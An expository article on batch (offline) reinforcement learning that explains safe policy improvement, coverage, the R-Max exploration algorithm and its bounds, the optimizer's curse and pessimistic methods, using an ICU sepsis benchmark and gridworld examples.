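# Optimism, Pessimism and Safe Policy Improvement from Batch Data in Reinforcement Learning

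## Learning from a fixed batch and what counts as a safe improvement

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the learner, chooses an action, observes what follows and receives a number called a reward. Its task is to choose actions that collect as much reward as possible over time. The learner usually gathers its own experience by trying actions, and its early choices are often bad. Many of the field's best-known successes came from simulators, where a bad choice wastes only computing time.

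In batch reinforcement learning, also known as offline reinforcement learning, the learner receives a fixed set of recorded interactions and must produce a policy, a rule for choosing actions, without collecting more data before the policy is used. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, trace the need for this to applications in which patients, students or customers are part of the environment. Accurate simulators of people are hard to build, so experiments have to involve real people, and early ones can do harm. Learning from records of normal operations avoids this risk. Jamieson's university lecture *Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds the case in which the environment that produced the data no longer exists.

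### States, actions and values

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Doctors in intensive care treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and adjust the doses as the patient's condition changes. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) turned the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients into a small public benchmark for learning algorithms. They warn against drawing medical conclusions from it, but it makes a good working example.

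The benchmark is a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard mathematical description of a sequential decision problem. An MDP has these parts:

- **States.** A state summarises the patient's condition during a four-hour block. The benchmark sorts patients' measurements into 713 such states and adds three more to mark the end of a stay.
- **Actions.** An action is a pair of doses, one for fluids and one for vasopressors, which gives 25 combinations.
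- **Transition probabilities.** P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that a patient in state s who receives action a will next be in state s′.
- **Rewards.** Survival earns 1. Death, and every step before the end, earns 0.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the patient got there. This is a simplification for real patients. Choudhary and colleagues note that a policy based only on the current state may change vasopressor doses abruptly, which can itself be dangerous.

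A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing action a in state s. The return of one episode, here one hospital stay, is the sum of its discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. An earlier sepsis model by Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues used γ = 0.99, which weights survival by 0.90 if it comes ten blocks later and by 0.74 if it comes thirty blocks later, and so favors quick recoveries. Choudhary and colleagues set γ to 1 because they wanted to reward survival regardless of how soon it came. In problems with no natural end, γ has to stay below 1 to keep the sum finite. If no single reward exceeds R, the return is then at most R/(1 − γ).

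The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the average return from that state onwards when every action follows the policy. The average of V^π(s) over the states in which patients arrive is the policy's expected return, ρ(π). In ICU-Sepsis, with γ = 1, ρ(π) is the share of patients who survive.

To compare actions, a learner needs a finer quantity. The Q-value, Q^π(s, a), is the average return from taking action a once in state s and following π from then on:

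Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a moderate dose of fluids moves a patient to a stable state with probability 0.7 and to a worse one with probability 0.3. Under the doctors' usual policy, 90% of patients survive from the stable state and 60% from the worse one. The Q-value of the moderate dose is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. If a high dose splits patients evenly between the two states, its Q-value is 0.75, so the moderate dose is better. A learner that knew every transition probability could improve a policy by repeating this comparison in each state until the policy stopped changing.

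### The batch and the estimated model

A batch learner does not know the transition probabilities. It has the batch D, a list of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The basic unit of evidence is the state-action pair, meaning one action taken in one situation, and N(s, a) is the number of times the pair appears in the batch. Dividing counts gives an estimate of each transition probability:

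P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a).

These fractions and the average observed rewards form the estimated model, an MDP that treats the frequencies in the data as the true probabilities. The simplest batch method returns the best policy for the estimated model.

The policy that collected the data is called the behaviour policy, or often the logging policy in papers on one-step problems. For ICU-Sepsis, it is the practice of the treating clinicians, which Choudhary and colleagues estimate from how often each dose appears in each state. The baseline policy is the one already in use, and the new policy must perform at least as well as it does. The two are usually the same, but they can differ, for instance when a company wants to improve a hand-written telephone dialogue system but has data from a trial that chose replies at random.

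### Thin data and random outcomes

A learner cannot be sure how the next patient will respond, for two reasons. The first is randomness in the world, called aleatoric uncertainty. In the invented example, 30% of patients on the moderate dose get worse even though the dose is right, and more data would not change that. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. The learner's estimate of the 30% figure may be wrong, but this uncertainty shrinks as the number of records grows.

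The error of an average shrinks slowly as observations are added. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability on which Jamieson builds most of the lecture, bounds this error for n independent observations. If each observation is between 0 and 1, the average lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, 20 observations guarantee an error of at most about 0.30, and 2,000 reduce that to about 0.03. The bound is conservative because it has to hold for any distribution, but sharper bounds also shrink with the square root of n, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as much data.

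Small counts can distort an estimated model badly. Komorowski and colleagues kept any action that occurred more than five times in a state. When Choudhary and colleagues built a model with that threshold, its best policy appeared to save 96% of patients, against 77% who survived in the records. With a threshold of 20, the figure fell to 88%. Choudhary and colleagues suspect that the extra survival came from rare treatments that happened to precede good outcomes. That explanation fits a further test, in which they removed actions from both models at random and results varied more in the model with the low threshold.

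A bigger batch does not always help, because the behaviour policy determines which states and actions the records cover. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a machine that wears out through ten stages and an operator who must decide when to replace it. If a cautious operator replaces it early, years of records would contain thousands of observations of a nearly new machine and almost none of a worn one still running.

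Coverage is how well the data include the states and actions that a given policy would visit. The same batch may cover one policy well and another hardly at all. Jiang and Xie measure coverage with the concentrability coefficient, C. For each state-action pair, they divide the share of the new policy's time spent on that pair by the pair's share of the data, and C is the largest of these ratios. If a new policy would spend 5% of its decisions on a treatment that makes up 0.05% of the records, C is at least 100. In their basic error bound for estimating a policy's value, the number of records needed grows in proportion to C, so this policy needs at least 100 times as many as one with a coefficient of 1. If the policy uses a pair that never occurs in the batch, C is infinite. Steier's survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that consistent improvement is then impossible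 without further assumptions.

Real records leave large gaps. ICU-Sepsis has 713 patient states and 25 doses, which make 17,825 pairs. In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) count only 2,238 pairs that pass the threshold of 20. Even the clinicians' estimated policy chooses at least one rarely logged treatment in 48% of simulated stays.

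### The safe improvement criterion

With gaps like these, a learner can seldom promise the best possible policy. Safe policy improvement asks for something more modest. Let π_b be the baseline and π the new policy, with both returns measured in the true environment. The method must ensure that

Pr( ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

In words: with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is at least the baseline's minus ζ.

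The slack ζ is the loss that the user will tolerate. If the baseline saves 78% of patients and ζ is 0.02, a new policy that saves 76% still meets the criterion, although it means twenty more deaths per thousand patients. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) point out in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can therefore satisfy the improvement criterion without being an improvement.

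The failure probability δ accounts for the chance that the batch is misleading. With δ = 0.05, a method given a hundred separate batches from the same hospital should return a policy below the permitted level for about five of them at most. This is not the share of patients who come to harm, and a hospital with one batch cannot tell whether that batch is misleading. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) starts from a Bayesian version, in which the batch is fixed and the probability is taken over the environments that remain plausible given the data.

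A method can always meet the criterion by keeping the baseline unchanged. The practical aim is to find the policy with the highest estimated return among those that pass, and methods differ in how much improvement they find. Because the criterion concerns an average, a policy that raises survival overall could pass even if it lowers survival for some group of patients.

Laroche and colleagues argue that such a promise is needed because withdrawing a bad policy is often slow. Many systems run on large numbers of separate devices that their makers cannot patch quickly. In crop management or clinical tests, the result of a decision may take years to appear. A bad policy can stay in force all that time, and some of the damage may be irreversible. Steier applies the same standard to policies learned from hospital records, arguing that nobody should deploy one without certifying, at a stated level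 of confidence, that it improves on the status quo.

The criterion does not cover other meanings of "safe" in reinforcement learning. Often the word refers to a separate cost limit. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) sets out this formulation, in which the designer marks certain states as costly, sets a maximum for the expected total cost and seeks the highest return within it. A sepsis policy could beat the clinicians on survival and still exceed a hospital's limit on some side effect. Galesloot and colleagues treat performance and safety as two guarantees. They note that safe policy improvement assumes the baseline is safe, and they add a filter that removes actions with too high a worst-case risk of reaching a forbidden state.

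In other research, "safe" means avoiding hazards while exploring, such as when a robot must learn to walk without falling down the stairs. A batch learner does not explore, so this problem does not arise until deployment. Laroche and colleagues also set aside interruptibility, which concerns whether people can stop a learning system without teaching it to avoid being stopped.

### What to assume about an action hardly seen

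ICU-Sepsis has 15,587 state-action pairs with too few records to support an estimate, and any method that values a policy using them must assume something about what they do. Alif and colleagues calculated how much depends on the assumption. If every rarely logged treatment leads to death, a policy that picks doses at random saves 1% of patients. If every such treatment leads to survival, the same policy saves 99.7%. The best policy that keeps to well-logged treatments saves 87.5% under either assumption. Random dosing is thus either a catastrophe or the better choice, and further analysis of the same records cannot settle which. (The benchmark's default, which treats a rare action as an average of the common ones, puts random dosing at 78%, level with the clinicians.)

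How a learner should value an action it has hardly seen depends on whether it can try the action. A learner that can still experiment does well with optimism, which assigns an uncertain action the highest plausible value. In the R-Max algorithm, for example, this high value leads the learner to try the action, and the results correct the value if it was wrong. A learner with a fixed batch can't make that correction until after deployment, when the error already affects users. Most batch methods therefore either adopt pessimism, which assigns the action the lowest plausible value, or follow the baseline wherever data are scarce, as the SPIBB method of Laroche and colleagues does. With either approach, a good treatment that doctors rarely used will stay rare. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this drawback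 is more serious when a policy will go on learning after deployment, because an action that training has nearly ruled out may be hard to recover later, even if it would have turned out well.

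## How R-Max explores by assuming the best

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) presents the R-Max algorithm, which is built on optimism about untried actions. Researchers already used this kind of optimism, and it often worked, but nobody had given a general reason why. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that it leads to near-optimal reward in a number of steps that grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the size of the problem.

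Their paper covers two-player games, in which an opponent's move also affects what happens next. An MDP is the special case in which the opponent has only one move, so the algorithm applies directly to MDPs. Suppose a robot is in a building of 25 rooms, laid out five by five. It has four actions, one for each direction, which makes 100 state-action pairs. Doors sometimes jam or send the robot into the wrong room. Each pair gives a fixed reward between 0 and 1, and the robot starts with no information about the rewards or the doors.

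### The algorithm step by step

The user gives R-Max the number of states S, the number of actions A, the highest possible reward Rmax, a tolerated error ε, a failure probability δ and a planning length T.

1. Build a fictitious model by adding one imaginary state to the real ones. Every action in every real state pays Rmax and leads with certainty to the imaginary state. Every action there pays Rmax again and leads back to the same place. Label all real pairs "unknown".
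2. Compute the policy that collects the most reward over the next T steps in this model.
3. Follow that policy for T steps, or until some pair becomes known.
4. After each action, record the reward and the next state. If this was the pair's first trial, replace Rmax in the model with the observed reward.
5. When a pair has K₁ recorded trials, label it "known" and replace its imaginary transition with the observed frequencies.
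6. Go back to step 2 and plan again with the updated model.

A known pair therefore behaves as it does in the estimated model, while an unknown pair leads to a state where every step gives the maximum reward. An unknown pair still leads there after a poor first trial. If T is 50 and an unknown door gives a reward of 0, the model still predicts 49 units of reward from the remaining steps. Later versions of R-Max allow random rewards and keep a pair's whole value at the maximum until it has had enough trials.

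R-Max explores because the best plan in its model often runs through an unknown state-action pair. It has no separate exploration rule and takes no random actions. Suppose the robot has found a circuit of rooms that yields a reward of 0.6 per step, and the nearest unknown door is five steps away, with no reward on the way. In the model, going to that door yields a total reward of 45 over 50 steps, or 0.9 per step, so the robot leaves the circuit for the door.

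### Why the plan either earns or explores

Brafman and Tennenholtz measure success by average reward per step, without discounting. Some good policies need time before their average settles. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, illustrate this with a process that gives no reward until it jumps, with a small probability Δ per step, to a state that gives high reward forever. Any learner needs about 1/Δ steps to see the benefit. Kearns and Singh define a policy's mixing time as the number of steps after which its expected average stays within ε of its long-run value. In R-Max, T is this mixing time, and the benchmark is the best policy that settles within T steps.

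The central lemma concerns a single plan of T steps. If we assume for now that the model is exactly right about the known pairs, then for any margin α between 0 and 1, either the plan's expected average reward is within α of the best achievable, or the plan tries an unknown pair with probability at least α/Rmax, or both.

The proof starts from the fact that the model never undervalues anything. Unknown pairs promise at least as much as they can deliver, so the best plan in the model, π, has a model value at least as high as the real value of the truly optimal policy, π*. Next, compare what π earns in the model with what it earns in reality. Any run that stays within known pairs earns the same in both. A run that touches an unknown pair can earn less in reality, but the difference in average reward is at most Rmax. If p is the probability of such a run, then

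V_real(π) ≥ V_model(π) − p·Rmax ≥ V_real(π*) − p·Rmax.

If p is below α/Rmax, the plan falls short of the optimum by less than α. If the plan falls short by more, p must be larger, and the robot has a good chance of learning something. Suppose Rmax = 1, the model predicts that the robot's plan will average 0.9, the plan really averages 0.5, and the best real policy averages 0.7. The plan's real average is 0.4 below the prediction, so the plan has at least a 40% chance of reaching an unknown pair.

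Each of the 100 pairs becomes known after K₁ trials, so the robot can try unknown pairs at most 100·K₁ times. With α = 0.1, each plan that falls short has at least a one-in-ten chance of trying an unknown pair, so the expected number of such plans is at most 1,000·K₁. If the robot keeps running for long enough after that, the good plans outweigh the early losses in its average reward.

In practice the model is only approximately right about known pairs. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that if every estimated transition probability is within ε/(S·T·Rmax) of the truth, every policy's average reward over T steps in the model is within ε of its true value. They divide the failure probability δ equally among inaccurate estimates, attempts to explore that repeatedly fail, and actual rewards that fall below their expected values. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, R-Max attains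 an expected average reward within 2ε of that of the best policy that mixes in T steps, after a number of steps polynomial in S, A, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. A user who does not know T can run the algorithm with T = 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, and the theorem still holds.

### How many trials make a pair known

For an MDP, the paper's threshold becomes

K₁ = max( (4·S·T·Rmax/ε)³, −6 ln³(δ/(6·S·A)) ) + 1.

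If the robot has a mixing time of 50, a maximum reward of 1 and an error of 0.1, the first term is (4·25·50/0.1)³ = 50,000³, or about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ trials of each pair. With δ = 0.05 the second term is only about 5,000, so it has no effect. A simulator running a million steps per second would need about four years for each of the robot's hundred pairs.

This number is so large in great part because the proof is loose. The formula has a factor of 4 where the derivation needs only 2, which alone makes the threshold eight times too large. The formula contains a cube because Brafman and Tennenholtz let the error in an observed frequency shrink with the cube root of the number of trials. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the error shrinks with the square root, so about 3 billion trials would give the same accuracy. Brafman and Tennenholtz admitted having little intuition about how well R-Max would perform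 in practice.

Later work changed the measure of success as well as the threshold. The annotated history *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* credits Sham Kakade's 2003 thesis with removing the mixing time. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, use Kakade's measure, which counts the steps on which the learner's policy is worse than the optimum by more than ε, judged from the state the learner is in at that moment. They use discounted returns and rewards between 0 and 1, and their threshold m is proportional to

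(S + ln(S·A/δ))·Vmax² / (ε²(1 − γ)²),

where Vmax is an upper limit on any state's value, at most 1/(1 − γ). To compare this roughly with the first formula, set γ to 0.98, which gives a horizon of about 50 steps. An error of 0.1 per step then corresponds to an error of 5 in the discounted return. The expression comes to about 8 million, times a constant that Strehl and colleagues leave unspecified. Their bound on the total number of poor steps, ignoring logarithms, is S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶). The S² is there because the model contains S·A·S transition probabilities and the proof requires all of them to be accurate.

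They also proved that any algorithm must take at least roughly S·A/ε² poor steps in the worst case, which left a gap of at least a factor of S between the upper and lower bounds. *MoRMax*, a variant that keeps collecting fresh batches of trials, removed that factor. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists its bound as S·A/(ε²(1 − γ)⁶). In *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, Lattimore and Hutter (2012) matched upper and lower bounds up to logarithms for environments where each action has at most two possible outcomes. For episodes of fixed length H, Steier reports a settled rate of S·A·H³/ε² episodes, again ignoring logarithms.

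R-Max needs most of its steps because actions have random results. If an action always had the same result in a given state, R-Max would need to try each state-action pair only once. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) proves that R-Max then needs at most S·A·T steps, which is 5,000 for the robot.

People who run R-Max choose the threshold by experiment. In *V-MAX*, Rao and Whiteson (2012) tested thresholds up to 2,000 in runs of 25,000 steps, far too short for any of the theoretical values to matter. In Anchor, one of their test problems, most actions pay a modest reward immediately, and the only route to the best state starts with an action that pays nothing and usually fails. R-Max's total reward there fell overall as the threshold rose beyond 100, because the learner spent so much of the run on trials.

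A threshold can also be too low. Suppose an action opens a door to a large reward 3% of the time. The chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 54%, and the chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 5%. R-Max stops updating its estimate for a state-action pair once the number of trials reaches the threshold, so a learner with a threshold of 20 would more likely than not conclude permanently that the action never opens the door.

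### What a disappointing trial costs

Exploring by optimism loses some reward even when it works as intended. Suppose the robot chooses each day between two delivery routes. The familiar one earns 0.8 on average. The other earns only 0.3 on average, but the robot has never tried it, so the version of R-Max for random rewards values it at the maximum of 1. With a threshold of 20, the estimate stays at 1 until the robot has taken the worse route for 20 days. The estimate then drops to about 0.3, and the robot goes back to the familiar route, having lost an average of 0.5 a day, or 10 in total.

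With a threshold of 2,000, the robot would lose 1,000 in reward making the same discovery. It loses reward separately on each bad route, so ten bad routes lose ten times as much as one. If the new route had earned 0.9, the robot would have lost nothing in the trials and gained 0.1 a day for as long as it worked there. R-Max accepts a limited loss on each state-action pair for the chance of a gain without a time limit. This trade suits a learner that will run for a long time and whose mistakes do little harm, which is what the average-reward criterion assumes. Kearns and Singh describe the early losses as "youthful mistakes", which a long enough run makes up for. Under discounting, a learner can never make up for them, because early rewards carry the most weight.

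Rao and Whiteson's own algorithm, V-MAX, reduces the cost by using the trials as they arrive. After n of the m required trials, it values a pair at

(n/m) × (current estimate) + (1 − n/m) × Vmax.

In V-MAX, each disappointing result lowers a state-action pair's estimated value a little, so the learner can stop trying that pair early. V-MAX has the same theoretical bound as R-Max, and it collected substantially more reward on both of Rao and Whiteson's test problems.

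### Relatives of R-Max

R-Max grew out of E³ (Explicit Explore or Exploit), the algorithm in Kearns and Singh's paper. E³ also separates known from unknown, but it labels whole states. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least there. In a known state, it computes two plans. For the exploitation plan, it assumes that unknown states give no reward. Since no reward is negative, the plan's computed value is, up to estimation error, a lower bound on its true return. Pessimistic batch methods use a similar construction. If this bound is close enough to the best achievable return, E³ follows the exploitation plan. Otherwise it follows the exploration plan, which ignores ordinary rewards and aims only to reach unknown states.

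E³ must know the best achievable return to choose between the two plans, or else explore first whenever an unknown state is within reasonable reach. R-Max needs to do neither, because it makes a single plan using both real and imaginary rewards. Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted this for games, where an opponent might block a learner that had committed to exploring. If the opponent keeps an R-Max learner among known pairs, the learner earns the return its model predicted.

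Interval estimation adjusts its optimism about each option to the amount of data the learner has. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain it with a bandit problem, a one-step decision among several options with unknown average payoffs. The learner computes a confidence interval for each option's average payoff and picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB), the top of the interval. This family of rules is named UCB after that bound. An option can have a high bound because its observed payoffs are high or because the learner has little data on it.

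The two delivery routes show how upper confidence bounds differ from a fixed threshold. Suppose the robot computes its bounds with Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence, and the familiar route has averaged 0.8 over 100 trips, which gives an upper bound of 0.94. After four trips averaging 0.3, the new route has a bound of 0.98, so the robot tries it again. After the fifth trip the bound is 0.91, and the robot returns to the familiar route. As more trips bring the familiar route's bound down towards 0.8, the robot tries the new route about three more times. By then it has spent eight days on the bad route and lost 4, compared with 20 days and a loss of 10 under R-Max.

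In an MDP, the same idea becomes a bonus added to the estimated value of each pair:

Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + β/√N(s, a).

Here r̂ is the average observed reward, and β sets the strength of the optimism. The bonus shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the count, as the error of an average does. Because V(s′) includes the bonuses of later states, the learner will also travel towards states it has rarely visited. Subtracting the bonus instead gives a lower confidence bound, the pessimistic counterpart for fixed data. Rao and Whiteson found that the optimistic method far outperformed R-Max on a problem where the learner could always return to the start. On Anchor it did worse than V-MAX, because the learner pursued modest rewards along the way instead of looking for the best state. It also needed careful tuning of β.

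R-Max and E³ both depend on a learner that can tell which of its estimates are accurate. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) turned this requirement into a general framework called KWIK. For each question, a KWIK learner must either give an answer accurate to within ε or reply "I don't know", after which it observes the outcome. It may reply "I don't know" only a limited number of times. For instance, estimating a coin's bias to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes at most 185 such replies.

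Their example is a traveller who repeatedly crosses a network of roads. The cost of each road is a weighted sum of three known features, but the traveller does not know the weights. One trip along the middle path costs 13. A standard regression fitted to that trip predicts a cost of 14 for the top path, which really costs 12, so a traveller who trusts the prediction takes the middle path forever. A KWIK learner recognises that it has no data yet on one of the top path's features, provisionally sets the unknown cost to zero, and tries the path on the second trip.

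KWIK extends the logic of R-Max to problems where a table of counts would be too large to be practical, since one observation can make many state-action pairs known at once. However, Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, point out that the standard framework covers only learners whose class of models contains the true environment exactly. They study what happens without that assumption.

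### What the guarantee assumes

R-Max requires the highest possible reward, Rmax, as an input. If the user sets Rmax at 0.5 and the robot has already found a circuit that yields 0.6, unknown doors look worse than the circuit and the robot never opens them. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest raising the figure whenever the learner sees a reward that reaches it, but they caution that an estimate that starts too low may not produce enough exploration. A figure that is too high is safer but requires more experience, since doubling Rmax multiplies the original threshold by eight. Strehl and colleagues show that if the user can supply a separate upper limit on the value of each pair, the learner will, with high probability, never try a pair whose limit is clearly below the best value available in that state.

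The guarantee also assumes that the learner can recover from its mistakes. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider their results interesting mainly for environments in which every state is reachable from every other. Strehl and Littman describe an extreme case where the first action leads irreversibly to either a high-reward region or a low-reward one. No algorithm without prior knowledge can be sure of choosing correctly, and Kakade's measure does not penalise a wrong choice, because it compares the learner with the best policy from its current state. By this measure, a robot that falls down a stairwell, where every action gives a reward of 0, behaves optimally from then on. In a hospital, the learner could start again with each new patient, even if an experimental dose had killed the previous one.

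Finally, every visit to an unknown pair has to produce a new observation. A plan that earns little reward is acceptable under the lemma only because it is likely to add to the counts, and once the counts are high enough, R-Max replaces the imaginary rewards with real ones. With a fixed batch the counts never grow, so the imaginary rewards stay in the model.

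## Why high estimates mislead when no new data can arrive

A batch learner tends to overvalue the action it picks even if it estimates values directly from the data, without R-Max's imaginary rewards. Suppose it must choose among 100 actions that are all truly worth 0.5. It has 25 yes-or-no outcomes for each, so its estimates are right on average but have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The learner picks the action with the highest estimate, which will be about 0.75 on average, even though the action is worth only 0.5.

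Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on business decisions in which analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for options of equal value. The average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.54 with ten and about 2.5 with 100.

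The proof compares the chosen action with the truly best action. The chosen action's estimate is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large. The best action's error averages zero, so the chosen action's error must average zero or more.

When all the actions are equally good, the learner gets less than it estimated but loses nothing by its choice. It can lose a lot when some actions have more data than others. If we add one more action that is worth 0.7, with so many records that its estimate is almost exact, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the other hundred has an estimate above 0.7. The learner then chooses an action worth 0.2 less than the best one.

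Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give an extreme case with 1,000 actions. One action succeeds 99% of the time and has 10,000 records, while each of the others succeeds 1% of the time and has one record. About ten of the bad actions will have a perfect average because their only record is a success, but the good action's average is almost certainly below 1. The greedy rule therefore nearly always picks an action that succeeds 1% of the time. Choosing the action with the highest lower confidence bound avoids this. With Hoeffding's inequality at 95%, the good action's bound is about 0.98, and every other action's bound is below 0, even if its one record is a success.

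As an alternative to pessimism, Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, a judgement of what values were plausible before the data came in. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, one success in one trial gives an estimate of 0.67, and the good action ranks first with 0.99. The correction is exact only if the prior is right, and Ben-Haim asks where such a prior is supposed to come from.

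### How backups carry errors from state to state

In problems with many states, a learner usually computes values by repeating an update called a Bellman backup:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over the actions a′ available in the next state s′.

Each backup uses the highest estimate among the next actions, so the optimizer's curse applies every time. Later backups pass the error on to other estimates, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

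The invented sepsis example shows the damage this can do. The moderate dose of fluids was better than the high dose, at 0.81 against 0.75, because it sent 30% of patients to the worse state instead of 50%. Suppose two patients in the worse state received a rare treatment and both lived, although the treatment really saves only half. The learner then values the worse state at 1. After one backup, the moderate dose is worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.93 and the high dose 0.95, so the learner switches to the high dose. Its estimated survival rate is 95%, but the actual rate will be 70%. Two records from a later state can therefore lead the learner to choose the wrong dose, even if it has thousands of records of both doses.

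Small errors also add up over many steps. Suppose every state offers 100 actions like those in the first example, all leading to the same next state. With γ = 0.98, each state is truly worth 0.5/(1 − 0.98) = 25. The learner estimates a reward of about 0.75 at every step, so it values each state at about 37.5.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) splits the error in a state-action pair's value into two parts. The first comes from errors in the pair's estimated transition probabilities, weighted by the values of the states they lead to. The second is the discounted average of the errors at the pairs that follow. A policy's estimated value is exact for every possible reward function only if the estimated model is correct for every pair the policy visits.

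More data can make results worse before it makes them better. In *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues (2020) tested several methods on a two-step problem with a rare transition, running them 100 times at each batch size. Standard methods found the best policy less often as the batch grew, because rare events began to appear in the data, too few to evaluate reliably but enough to be used in the backups. These methods recovered only once the batch was very large.

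### Why one overestimate is enough

Buckman and colleagues turned this into a bound on regret, here the shortfall in return compared with the best policy, π*. Write ρ(π) for a policy's true return, ρ̂(π) for the learner's estimate, and π̂ for the policy with the highest estimate. Then

ρ(π*) − ρ(π̂) ≤ min { [ρ(π*) − ρ(π)] + [ρ(π) − ρ̂(π)] } + max { ρ̂(π) − ρ(π) },

where the minimum and the maximum each run over all policies π.

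To see why, take any policy π. The learner chose π̂, so its estimate for π̂ is at least as high as its estimate for π. The regret is therefore at most how far π falls short of the best policy, plus how much the learner underestimates π, plus how much it overestimates π̂. This holds for every π, so we can pick the one that makes the sum of the first two amounts smallest, which gives the minimum. We don't know in advance which policy the learner will choose, so the last amount has to allow for the largest overestimate of any policy.

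The first term is small if the learner does not badly underestimate one good policy, which records from a competent operator usually ensure, but the second is small only if the learner does not badly overestimate any policy. In the thousand-action example, the first term is almost zero and the second is 0.99, and the greedy rule actually loses 0.98.

Buckman and colleagues argue that in most real problems, as in this example, good policies are rare, bad ones are extremely common, and no batch can test them all. ICU-Sepsis, with 713 states and 25 doses, has 25⁷¹³ deterministic policies, a number with 997 digits. The argument is plausible but informal. Counting policies exaggerates the danger, because policies that agree in most states share most of their errors, and Smith and Winkler noted that shared errors reduce the disappointment.

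The bound also shows how optimism affects learning from a fixed batch. Suppose each estimate is within a known margin μ(π) of the truth, and the learner values each policy at ρ̂(π) − α·μ(π). It can then underestimate a policy by at most (1 + α)·μ(π) and overestimate it by at most (1 − α)·μ(π). Setting α to 0 gives the greedy rule, 1 gives full pessimism, and −1 gives an optimistic bonus. (Buckman and colleagues consider only values from 0 to 1, but the same steps work for −1.) If the best policy has a margin of 0.02 and the least-known policy has a margin of 0.4, the bound on regret is 0.02 + 0.4 = 0.42 for the greedy rule and 0.04 for full pessimism. With the optimistic bonus it is 0.8, because the bonus doubles the largest possible overestimate and reduces the largest possible underestimate of the best policy by only 0.02.

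A useful penalty has to be larger where there is less data, because subtracting the same amount from every policy's estimate would leave the ranking unchanged. Optimistic and pessimistic rules perform equally well, up to constant factors, when judged by their worst case over all bandit problems, so the bound does not prove that pessimism is the best rule by every standard.

### What further trials would correct

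In the thousand-action example, a greedy learner that could keep acting would soon recover. It would try one of the ten lucky actions, almost certainly see it fail, and cut that action's estimate from 1 to 0.5. After about ten such trials, it would have lost about 10 in reward and would settle on the good action. A policy fixed from the batch loses 0.98 on every decision, or 980 over a thousand decisions.

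Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates may even help an online learner, because they lead it to explore. The errors that last online are underestimates, because a learner that avoids an action gets no new data on it. The optimistic bonus in R-Max and UCB guards against this. In a fixed batch, neither error gets corrected, but a policy that chooses the actions with the highest estimates will favor overestimated ones.

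### Tests on a gridworld and four small games

Buckman and colleagues checked their predictions first on a grid of 8 × 8 squares with four directions of movement, which makes 256 state-action pairs. A move went in a random direction 20% of the time. Each pair paid 0 or 1 with its own fixed probability, on average 0.75, and γ was 0.99. They compared four learners:

- **Imitation** copies the action frequencies in the data.
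- **Naive** finds the best policy for the estimated model.
- **Uncertainty-aware** subtracts a penalty that grows as records get scarcer.
- **Proximal** penalises departures from the behaviour policy, however many records there are.

In the first experiment, the batch held 2,000 moves, about eight per pair if spread evenly, and the behaviour policy ranged from completely random to optimal. The results are averages over 1,000 trials. The naive learner did well on random data but badly when the behaviour policy was nearly deterministic, because many pairs then had no records and the learner filled them in with random guesses. Imitation did well only when the behaviour policy was good. The uncertainty-aware learner did best overall.

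In the second experiment, the behaviour policy acted optimally half the time and randomly otherwise, and the batch grew from one move to 200,000. The naive and uncertainty-aware learners approached the optimum, but the proximal learner didn't, because its penalty remains even when the data describe the grid perfectly.

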